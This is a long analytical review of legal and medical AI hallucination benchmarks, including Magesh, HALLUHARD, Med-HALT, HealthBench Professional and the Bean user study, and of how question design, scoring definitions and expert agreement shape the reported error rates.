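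Even perfect agreement between the two sets would not have shown what happens in real use, because the expert wrote the 142 questions for a test and didn't need the answers. Das and colleagues would have needed questions from people who wanted to know their rights or their employer's duties. The new set is useful for checking whether a result depends on the quirks of one group of question writers, and comparing the sets showed that some results do.

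### How often do false premises cause errors?

Tests have produced conflicting results on how well legal AI handles false-premise questions. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, all four systems hallucinated less often on these questions than on general research questions, and GPT-4 hallucinated on only two of the 22. Das and colleagues used new questions, and hallucination rates were higher for false-premise questions than for general research in ten of 12 comparisons. The false-premise rates ranged from 6.5% to 54.8%.

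The plausibility of the mistake in the question probably explains much of this. Ten of the 22 questions in the first study rested on absurd claims, like the theft of sunlight, and neither GPT-4 nor Lexis+ AI hallucinated on any of them. Another ten asked for a case that stood for the opposite of what a court had held. These were harder. Westlaw's tool hallucinated three times, and Lexis+ AI and GPT-4 twice each. Das and colleagues give the example of a question about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but a data protection law could plausibly contain one.

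The marking also helped the products in the first study. A product that said it could find no relevant authority was marked correct, but only on false-premise questions. Ask Practical Law AI had a hallucination rate of 5% on these questions because it gave incomplete answers to 20 of the 22. An incomplete answer is safer than agreeing with the user's false premise, but it doesn't correct it.

Test designers also choose the share of false-premise questions. It was 11% in the first study and 4% in the main benchmark that Das and colleagues used. In their new set, 26 of the 71 GDPR questions had false premises and, judging from the published percentages, so did 31 of the 71 civil code questions. None of these shares is based on a count of the questions clients or lawyers ask.

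### Conversations, web search and newer models

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, turned single questions into conversations. For the legal part, they reused four types of question from Magesh and colleagues, including bar exam questions and recent changes in law, and had a model write 50 more questions from California bar exams. Another model played the user and asked follow-up questions until the system under test had given three answers. Each answer had to cite sources for its factual claims. An automatic judge looked up the sources and marked a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it.

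The legal results cover 100 conversations per model and up to five claims from each answer. Without web search, the hallucination rate ranged from 33.5% of claims for GPT-5.2 with reasoning to 77.3% for the small GPT-5-nano. Web search reduced the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. That rise is probably noise, because GPT-5.2's rate without search varied between 25.7% and 33.5% at different reasoning lengths, with no consistent trend. Search helped much less in law than in medicine, where it cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 86% to 29%.

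The 33% for Opus 4.5 with search is a share of claims, while the 33% for Westlaw's tool is a share of answers, so the match is a coincidence. If a third of claims were hallucinated, independently of one another, more than 85% of answers with five claims would contain at least one hallucination. Fan and colleagues also count a true statement as hallucinated if its citation doesn't support it. Their main comparison of the judge with human markers used answers about academic research, not law.

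Their most useful addition is measuring the effect of follow-up questions. In the legal conversations, hallucination rates tended to rise in later answers. Across the benchmark, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. A test that stops after one answer can't detect either effect. But a model wrote the follow-up questions, and the conversations were based on questions from the earlier study, so they share its emphasis on exam problems and disputed points of law.

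Drozdov and colleagues, at the testing company Vals AI, evaluated 13 newer models released between February and June 2026. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law, spending about four hours on each. They based the questions on invented situations, such as one in which a trucking company wants to stop paying for leased trailers after their refrigeration fails. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions for up to three hours per question.

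An answer passed only if it met every requirement on the attorneys' list, which averaged nine items, and all its cited links led to the right sources. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, at 42.9% of the questions. GPT-5.5 passed on 40.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38.5%, while GPT-5.4-mini came last with 12.6%. Scores were far higher when partial credit was counted, and Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available marks.

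The 57% of answers that Opus 4.8 failed is not a hallucination rate, because many of them failed for omitting something, such as a statute or an exception, rather than for stating something false. An answer could also meet every requirement and still contain a false statement that no requirement covered. Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,300 words per answer, more than four times the length of the attorneys' own answers, so the requirements may not cover much of the text.

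The check on sources comes closer to measuring hallucination. Across all the models, 27.2% of answers passed, and another 4.3% met every legal requirement but failed because a citation was invalid or led to the wrong authority. That is about one in seven of the answers that met every legal requirement. Some of these failures may be broken web addresses rather than invented sources. The figure also leaves out bad citations in answers that failed for other reasons.

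Models did much better when they could search for sources. Without search, the pass rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every model with search beat every model without it. A firm whose assistant can search case law should therefore put little weight on tests of what a model remembers, such as the law questions in AA-Omniscience.

Someone choosing a model can use the results to sort models into broad groups, but not to rank them strictly. When Drozdov and colleagues compared each model with the one just below it on the same questions, only two of the 12 gaps were clearly larger than chance would explain. Pass rates also varied by area of law, averaging 44% for health law and 15% for family law, where the best model passed only 24% of the questions. The attorneys chose how many questions to write in each area, and they left out matters of strategy and judgment that have no single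 right answer. A family law practice would learn more from the family law results than from the overall score, but it would still need to check how closely its clients' problems resemble the test questions.

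## What have tests of medical AI established?

Most countries examine doctors before licensing them, so medicine has thousands of questions with official answers that a program can mark. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. Of these, 60% used public tests built from exams and the other 40% used hospital data. Other tests use simulated conversations or have people type their own messages, and results change a good deal as tests get closer to real use.

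### Exam questions with traps

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) turned exam questions from India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States into tests of hallucination. One question asks for the main cause of mitral stenosis, the narrowing of a heart valve, and offers congenital, rheumatic, coronary and infectious disease as options. The correct answer is rheumatic disease. In the "false confidence" test, the model has to judge whether a randomly suggested answer to a question like this is right. In the "none of the above" test, that phrase replaces the correct option, and the model has to choose it. A third test consists of 1,858 fake or nonsensical questions, some written by experts and the rest by GPT-3.5, which the model should recognise as fake.

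The models are all obsolete, but the share of questions they got right varied enormously from one trap to another:

| Model | False confidence | None of the above | Fake questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 42% | 78% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 28% | 72% |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 13% | 15% | 5% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 1% | 56% | 99% |

If every failure counts as a hallucination, Falcon 40B Instruct hallucinated on less than 1% of the fake questions and on 99% of the questions in the false confidence test. The fake-question part of the test contains no real questions, so a model that dismissed everything as fake would score 100%. The Falcon models' near-perfect scores on it therefore do not establish Pal and colleagues' conclusion that the models could tell real questions from fake ones.

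Med-HALT also has four memory tests, such as giving a research paper's title from its number in the PubMed database. Four models scored exactly 40.46% on at least one of these tests, and the plain version of Falcon 40B did so on three. The models are very unlikely to have all remembered the same number of papers. They probably gave a stock reply that counted as correct for 40.46% of the items, in which case those scores have little to do with memory.

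Altering an exam question can also make its answer key unreliable. When "none of the above" replaces "rheumatic disease" in the question about mitral stenosis, a model that chooses "infectious disease" is marked wrong. But that choice is defensible, because rheumatic fever, which causes the valve damage, follows a streptococcal infection.

Failures on these tests show that a model can go along with a false suggestion or a nonsense question. They are poor evidence of how often the model misleads patients, who rarely ask nonsense questions. Patients do make false assumptions, as the posts on r/AskDocs showed, but mistaking a small bump for lymphoma is understandable, and correcting that mistake requires different knowledge from recognizing nonsense.

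Researchers still use these designs. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reuses Med-HALT, and *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test, uses a model to write new questions of the same three kinds. *CLINIC* instructs the model to make them "extremely stealthy", and in the false confidence questions every option is wrong. Using a model that writes more deceptive questions would therefore raise the measured hallucination rate even if the tested model stayed the same.

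### From exams to patient records

Alaa and colleagues checked whether models' exam scores predict their performance on real cases. They used MedQA, a popular set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and records from a large academic medical centre. For each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten doctors' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the patient's plan. They then tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and several open models from a medical leaderboard on the questions and the cases.

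Alaa and colleagues also calculated $\alpha$, a model's accuracy on the cases whose matching exam question it had answered correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining cases, $\beta$, follows from the published figures. If $m$ is its accuracy on the exam and $a$ its accuracy on all the real cases, then

$$\beta = \frac{a - m\alpha}{1 - m}$$

because every question has the same number of cases. The results, with approximate values for $\beta$, are:

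| Model | Exam ($m$) | Real cases ($a$) | Exam question right ($\alpha$) | Exam question wrong ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model did worse on the real cases than on the exam, and exam scores did not predict how the models ranked on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues describe a "modest correlation" between the two scores, but the scores in their table have a correlation of about −0.06. Of the 21 pairs of models, 11 change order between the exam and the real cases, and one ties.

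They also conclude that a correct exam answer barely helps predict success on similar real cases, because $\alpha$ is only slightly higher than $a$. But $a$ includes the cases behind $\alpha$, so that comparison hides much of the effect. It is better to compare $\alpha$ with $\beta$, and for four of the seven models $\alpha$ is more than two and a half times as high. So an exam question can indicate whether one of these models is accurate about a particular drug or disease, even though the total score doesn't indicate which model will do best on patients' records.

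The scores are lower partly because the exam offers a list of answers and a patient's record doesn't. When Alaa and colleagues added more options to the exam questions, every model's accuracy fell. The patients' notes also mention many more medical concepts than the exam questions do, most of them irrelevant to the decision. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, which may account for much of its drop in score.

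None of these percentages converts directly into a hallucination rate. A missing answer counts as inaccurate even though it contains no false claim. The reference answer comes from the treating doctor's plan, so a reasonable alternative could also lower a model's score.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could also decide which information to gather. It used the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder or colon. The model started with the patient's account of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans before making a diagnosis. Privacy rules barred the researchers from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they tested only Llama 2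 and models derived from it, which are now very old.

The three main models made the right diagnosis in 59% to 68% of cases on average when given all the information, and in 46% to 55% when they had to request it. Four doctors who reviewed 80 of the cases with full information averaged about 88% to 93%, depending on where they worked.

More information didn't always improve accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on gallbladder inflammation was 18.5 points higher when it was given only the scan reports and the patient's history, rather than more of the record. Replacing "final diagnosis" with "main diagnosis" or "primary diagnosis" in the instructions changed accuracy on a single condition by up to 10.6 points. A test that used one fixed wording and a tidy summary of each case would miss both effects.

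Hager and colleagues counted one kind of invention, which was trying to use a tool that didn't exist. The models they tested did this about once every two to five patients. Software can easily catch many of these errors, but it takes a doctor to notice a plausible wrong diagnosis.

Hager and colleagues used real patient records, but their sample was not representative. They selected patients by final diagnosis and excluded those without laboratory tests or abdominal scans. Emergency doctors also see people whose abdominal pain comes from kidney stones or constipation, or has no identifiable cause. The results therefore don't establish how often the models would misdiagnose abdominal pain, let alone how often they would be wrong across a hospital.

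### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries to cover conversations, which exams and records leave out. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations across seven themes, each with marking criteria written by physicians. The conversations are simulated, and a model writes the next reply and earns points for meeting the criteria, such as asking for a missing fact or advising emergency care.

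*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real work. It uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. The conversations cover advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians worked on the marking criteria for each example. The researchers selected the 525 examples from 15,079 candidates, partly because they were difficult for OpenAI's recent models.

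That selection makes the score a poor guide to ordinary use. Difficult examples are about 3.5 times as common in the test as among the candidates. If they made up 10% of the candidates, they would make up about 35% of the test. A system that failed 60% of the difficult examples and 5% of the others would then fail 10.5% of the candidates but about 24% of the test.

About a third of the examples in the HealthBench Professional test come from physicians who were trying to make the model fail. Nobody needed the answers, so these are not real queries. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a physician's review of the test, separates them from the routine, good-faith examples. A hospital would learn more from a score for each group than from the combined score.

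OpenAI also had physicians answer every example, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher than they did. Selecting examples that were hard for OpenAI's own models should have counted against GPT-5.4, but the chat format may have helped it. When OpenAI's models outscored doctors on the original HealthBench in 2025, The Decoder reported the company's caution that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. The result is good evidence that the product writes better replies by these criteria, which is a narrower claim than that it is better at clinical work.

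The two tests gave different accounts of OpenAI's next improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on both, along with two variants of HealthBench. Hard is a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, and Consensus uses only criteria that physicians had agreed on. The main scores allow for the length of the reply, and the raw scores are in brackets:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
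|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) |
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) |

Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts for length. For a reply of $L$ characters,

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - k \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

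where $k$ is 2.99 for HealthBench and 1.47 for Professional. GPT-5.5's HealthBench replies averaged 2,313 characters, which cost it 1.9 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,764, which gained it 1.4. The adjustment turned a drop of 2.8 points into a rise of 0.5. On Professional, the newer model improved with or without it.

OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", the point at which differences between strong models mostly reflect noise in the test. This would explain why GPT-5, a much older model, has a slightly higher adjusted score (57.7) than GPT-5.6 Sol. Alternatively, the newer model may have improved at clinicians' tasks but not at the conversations in HealthBench, many of which involve ordinary people. The system card doesn't show which explanation is right.

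The two tests disagree on more than one pair of models. Of the 28 pairs among the eight OpenAI models in the card, the tests rank 18 in the same order and nine in opposite orders, with one tie (tau = 0.33). At most one of the rankings can match the order of the models' error rates in any given clinic, and the scores alone don't show which.

OpenAI reports that gains on Professional have been much better at predicting gains on other internal tests, which is evidence of convergent validity. Establishing criterion validity would require comparing the scores with errors in clinicians' everyday conversations.

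Neither score is a hallucination rate. A reply can lose points for leaving out a warning even if everything it says is true, or meet most criteria despite containing a dangerous falsehood. The same model scores 33.1 on Hard and 95.5 on Consensus, so subtracting a score from 100 can't give its error rate in use. OpenAI reports hallucinations separately, using conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

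### When people use the chatbot

In HealthBench, the user's messages are fixed before the tested model replies. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 people in the UK write their own messages. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to choose it. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

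The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group used a search engine or a trusted health website. The study ran from August to October 2024, so the models are old, but the design separates a model's knowledge from what people get out of using it.

When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as chatbot users and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

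The conversations show where some of the information went missing:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The model that did worst alone did best in conversation, though the differences in the second row are small enough to be chance. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the person added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Only 34% of those conditions were on the doctors' list, and people were poor at picking out the right ones.

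Most of these failures are not hallucinations. If someone leaves out a stiff neck and the model doesn't mention a brain haemorrhage, the model may have said nothing false. Raising a condition as a possibility isn't a false statement either, even if it turns out to be wrong. But some of the errors do qualify as hallucinations. In one conversation, a model told a British participant to call a partial US phone number and also "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. In two others, people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly sent to emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. These examples show that such errors happen, but 30 conversations are too few for a useful estimate of how often.

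Bean and colleagues then tested whether cheaper methods would have predicted the results. They first gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than participants' scores for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their scores for choosing an action in 26. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, but some were based on very few questions, such as the six on tinnitus.

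GPT-4o then played the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, doing better than people at both. They also behaved much more uniformly than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

Simulated patients' success at choosing an action weakly predicted real people's success. With GPT-4o as the assistant, people did only about 3.3 points better on scenarios where simulated patients did ten points better. Bean and colleagues found no relationship for naming conditions, but ten scenarios per model are too few to rule one out. For Command R+, the estimated slope was −0.01, plus or minus 0.51, which is compatible with a moderately useful simulation. The evidence against using simulated scores as real success rates is much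 stronger than the evidence that simulations can't predict which scenarios people will find difficult.

The participants were also role-playing, so their messages, though more realistic than a model's, were not real queries. They weren't ill or frightened, and they had a written description of their symptoms, which a real patient would have to put together from memory.

### Four assumptions that failed

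Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, blame gaps like these on assumptions that test makers leave unstated. They identify four that failed in recent studies:

- Users ask questions like the ones doctors write for tests.
- The model gets everything it needs in a single message.
- The model's answer is the final decision.
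- A convenient measure, such as users' opinions, tracks what happens to patients.

The first two failed in the studies by Hager and colleagues and by Bean and colleagues. The third also failed in Bean's study, because people made the final choice and often ignored good suggestions.

Raman and colleagues used data from Bean's study to estimate how much each assumption mattered. The models were 95% accurate when given the full scenario. Accuracy fell to 83% when they were given a single message written by a participant instead, to 64% when a whole conversation was allowed, and to 34% when the participants' final answers were counted. The last step accounts for about half of the total drop.

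A hallucination rate depends only on what the model writes. About half of the gap arose after the model had replied, so that half shouldn't count towards the model's error rate, and better test questions couldn't have closed it. The exact split is uncertain because changing the order of the steps could change the size of each, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Their 64% is also slightly below the 66% to 73% that Bean and colleagues report for conversations that mentioned a relevant condition.

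Surprisingly, conversations did worse than single messages, even though users can add facts as they go. Bean and colleagues saw two conversations in which the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

The fourth assumption failed in a study by Abaluck and colleagues (2026), summarised by Raman and colleagues. Health workers had an AI assistant while deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The assistant led them to reconsider their tests and diagnoses, and they preferred the notes written with its help, but they did not become better at testing the patients who needed it. Of all this evidence, the study comes closest to measuring care, and it suggests that workers' approval is a weak substitute for checking results. It did not measure how often the assistant's statements were false.

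Raman and colleagues propose that test makers publish a "BenchmarkCard" listing who wrote the questions, whether the information was complete and what the score measured. A hospital would then mark which of these conditions hold in its own wards. This would at least let the hospital notice that a single-message exam doesn't match its conditions before using it to choose a chatbot for patients, though the card can't supply a missing error rate.

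### Questions from clinical work

Some recent tests use real consultations. *MedRealMM* (2026) draws on text and images from JD Health, an online medical service in China. For each case, a model drafts marking criteria from the doctor's original reply, and physicians remove those that are too specific to that reply. Each criterion has a weight between −20 and 20, so a harmful statement can cancel out several good ones.

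This approach solves much of the problem of unrealistic questions, but the score still isn't an error rate. JD Health limits the length of doctors' replies, so the criteria also penalise replies that are too long, and a model could lose points for an accurate answer. Physicians would have to mark false statements separately to get a hallucination rate from the same consultations.

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) used 962 questions about the discharge summaries of real hospital patients, such as which drugs a patient went home with. Other researchers had written the questions for a test. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model chosen because it was prone to errors, answered 63.8% correctly. The other 348 answers make up the collection of what they call hallucinations.

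That definition is very broad. The paper's examples of errors include a list of drugs that leaves out two of the four, and a reply that a patient's potassium was "low" when the record gives 3.1. Both answers are incomplete, but neither necessarily contains a false statement. GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers into overlapping types and put 98% under factual errors, 82% under incomplete reasoning and 5.2% (about 18 answers) under fabricated sources. The same test could therefore give a hallucination rate of 36% if every wrong answer counts, or about 2% if only fabricated sources do.

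Error rates also depend on the mix of patients. BioMistral answered 74.1% of questions correctly when it had one discharge summary to read, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. A hospital whose patients are often readmitted would therefore see many more errors than one whose patients are mostly admitted only once, even with the same model and questions.

In HALLUHARD, 29% of the medical claims made by Claude Opus 4.5 with web search were hallucinated. Of the medical results covered so far, this is the closest to an ordinary hallucination rate, but it has the same limits as HALLUHARD's legal results.

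### Why errors in clinical notes look rarer

Hospitals also use AI to summarise records and write notes, and the error rates are often much lower than those for answering questions. Much of the difference can come from how errors are counted. Researchers often check notes sentence by sentence but grade an answer as a whole. Suppose that 1.5% of the sentences in AI-written notes contain something the source doesn't support, and each note has 30 sentences. If the errors are independent, about 36% of notes contain at least one, which is close to BioMistral's rate of wrong answers. Depending on how the errors cluster, the share of faulty notes could be anywhere from 1.5% to 45%, so the sentence rate alone doesn't show which product makes mistakes in more of its documents.

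The tasks also differ. A model that summarises a consultation is given the source, and many of its sentences repeat simple facts, such as the patient's age or the reason for the visit, which lowers the hallucination rate. Users usually ask questions about things they find hard, and the model may have to answer from memory. Summarising therefore mostly tests faithfulness to the source, while answering questions without documents tests factual accuracy.

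Studies also differ in whether they count omissions as hallucinations. A note that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no false sentences, so it would not raise a rate of hallucinated sentences. Liao and colleagues count the same kind of omission in an answer as a hallucination.

There is also no single standard for a correct note. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers 823 cases, 736 of them from live encounters with 168 patients. Two clinicians independently wrote criteria for each case, because what belongs in a note depends on the patient's history, the specialty, the type of visit and local habits. To compare an AI note writer with a question-answering assistant, a hospital would have to count errors per document for both and decide beforehand whether an omission is an error.

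## Who decides what counts as an error in law and medicine?

Every hallucination rate depends on a ground truth, which in law and medicine is often one expert's opinion or the majority view of a few. Clinicians who disagree about what belongs in a patient's note may also disagree about whether a sentence in it is false. Lawyers have the same difficulty with legal answers, since two careful lawyers can read a real case differently. Some errors, such as an invented court case, are beyond dispute.

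### Legal questions without a settled answer

In one answer collected by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that supposedly made certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot excuse a late filing. Anyone can confirm by reading the rules that no such paragraph exists. It is harder to determine whether the deadlines are in fact jurisdictional. Magesh and colleagues thought it unlikely, because the Supreme Court had rejected that view for a related provision.

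The correct answer can also depend on location. Each regional US federal appeals court binds only the lower federal courts in its own region. If two of these courts read a statute differently and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter, the same statement can be right in Texas and wrong in California. A question that names no place then has no single correct answer, and a good reply explains the split. Some questions are so new that no court has decided them.

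Experts can even disagree about whether the law is settled. Lexis+ AI wrote in one answer that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled on how employees must prove retaliation for taking family or medical leave. Magesh and colleagues marked this as a hallucination because a recent decision of that court controlled the question, and the conflicting rulings were older and from lower courts. A marker who read the recent decision more narrowly might have accepted the answer.

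The correct answer can also change after a test. In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that the Fifth Circuit allowed a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic violence restraining orders. This was wrong because the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal law that disarmed them. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, so the same answer would now be right about the law. It would still misstate the article it cited, which described the Fifth Circuit's decision correctly.

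Magesh and colleagues also counted an answer as hallucinated if it relied on an overruled case, though they concede that such a case might still help a lawyer begin research. A firm that uses the tool to find starting points could reasonably count fewer errors than one that copies its answers into court filings.

Grading against a written model answer still requires judgment. In *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, LLM judges compare each answer with a model solution and give credit for departures from it only if they are legally sound, which the judges must decide. Judges can also make mistakes by following a model answer too closely. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on Korean statutes, reports that its LLM judge agreed with human markers on 88.3% of answers but tended to reject correct answers that gave more detail than a short official reply.

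### Inference and invention in clinical notes

Medical sources also conflict, and advice changes with new evidence. *ARCagent* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for clinicians, gives the example of a doctor whose colleague recommends cognitive behavioural therapy for ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). England's 2007 guideline recommended the therapy for many patients. The 2021 replacement says the therapy is not a cure and limits its use to helping people manage symptoms. An answer based on the 2007 guideline would now be out of date.

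Clinical notes raise a different problem, because doctors routinely write down things that nobody said. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the clinical software company Augnito, includes a doctor's conversation with a man who has burning stomach pain after meals and takes ibuprofen almost every day. His father had ulcers. The doctor orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers but never names a disease. The AI-written note nevertheless lists peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis, which many doctors would consider a reasonable inference but a strict grader would count as a hallucination.

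Augnito's researchers had a model write notes for 100 anonymised conversations and then checked the claims under two definitions of an error. The strict LLM judge flagged anything not stated directly in the conversation. The revised judge accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would draw, and could consult medical reference databases.

| Marker | Mean hallucination rate |
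|---|---|
| Strict judge | 35.2% |
| Revised judge | 9.1% |
| Human markers | 10.4% |

Some of the reduction is uncontroversial. For example, the strict judge had flagged "lisinopril" because the patient used the drug's trade name, Zestril. *ARCagent* reports a similar problem with keyword marking, which gave answers an average score of 73.2%, while human markers gave 83.3%. The gap was largest for models that paraphrased clinical terms.

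Other changes are more debatable. The revised judge accepted the note's plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist if his symptoms persisted, because guidelines recommend it. That may be good medicine, but the doctor never mentioned a referral, so the note misrepresents the doctor's plan. The note also lists the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as "15 pack-years", the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years. In the published conversation, he never gives his age and says only that he smoked for about 15 years.

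The study is good evidence that changing the definition can change the rate almost fourfold, but much weaker evidence that 9% is the right figure. Augnito has an interest in a lower rate, and the paper credits only one named doctor with checking the notes. The similar averages also don't show that the revised judge and the human markers flagged the same claims, since two markers could each flag 10% of claims with no overlap.

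### How often do experts agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that two markers label the same way. That share can be misleading, because markers sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each marker used each label as many times as they actually did, but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

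Magesh and colleagues had an extra marker label 48 answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, using only the team's written instructions. The new labels matched the originals on 41 answers, or 85.4%, and kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. This is good agreement for difficult legal work, though with only 48 answers the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 73% to 93%. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the extra marker would have recorded a higher or lower hallucination rate, since disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

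Kappa is especially useful when errors are rare. If two markers each flagged a random 5% of answers, they would agree on 90.5% of all answers, but kappa would be zero.

Physicians agreed less often when they marked replies for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a particular criterion, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians who marked the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases, which is only a little worse than the legal result. However, they marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement (kappa) is only about 0.37, less than half the legal figure. The comparison is rough, because many HealthBench criteria are not about whether a reply is true.

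OpenAI's own range for agreement between physicians is 55% to 75%. This range is probably lower because the measure weights failures and passes equally, even though failures are rarer.

Harsh or lenient doctors explain little of this disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual markers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When only the medical evidence was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. This may be because doctors find it easy to agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a reply should acknowledge this.

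Missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained. Some may come from individuals judging inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked twice at the same breast biopsy with borderline abnormalities gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Test makers can probably get somewhat better agreement by adding the missing facts to a question, but that also makes the test less realistic.

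The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's factuality grader, a model with web access, agreed with human markers on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to be right about errors the people had missed. That is plausible, because checking hundreds of claims is tedious, but OpenAI was judging its own grader. Inspecting only the disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed.

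The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If 10% were false, a grader that approved every claim would agree with a perfect human marker 90% of the time. The system card reports neither the share of false claims nor kappa.

### Planted errors in medical answers

Tests such as HealthBench use rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. Markers can agree on every criterion and still miss a dangerous mistake if no criterion covers it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting errors in medical answers.

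OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from the HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench tests. Another model then added one error to a copy of each answer and left the rest unchanged. There were 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or a treatment unsafe for the patient. An LLM judge scored both versions using each test's rubric.

Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked 117 of the pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Each pair had two reviewers, who agreed on this 69.2% of the time.

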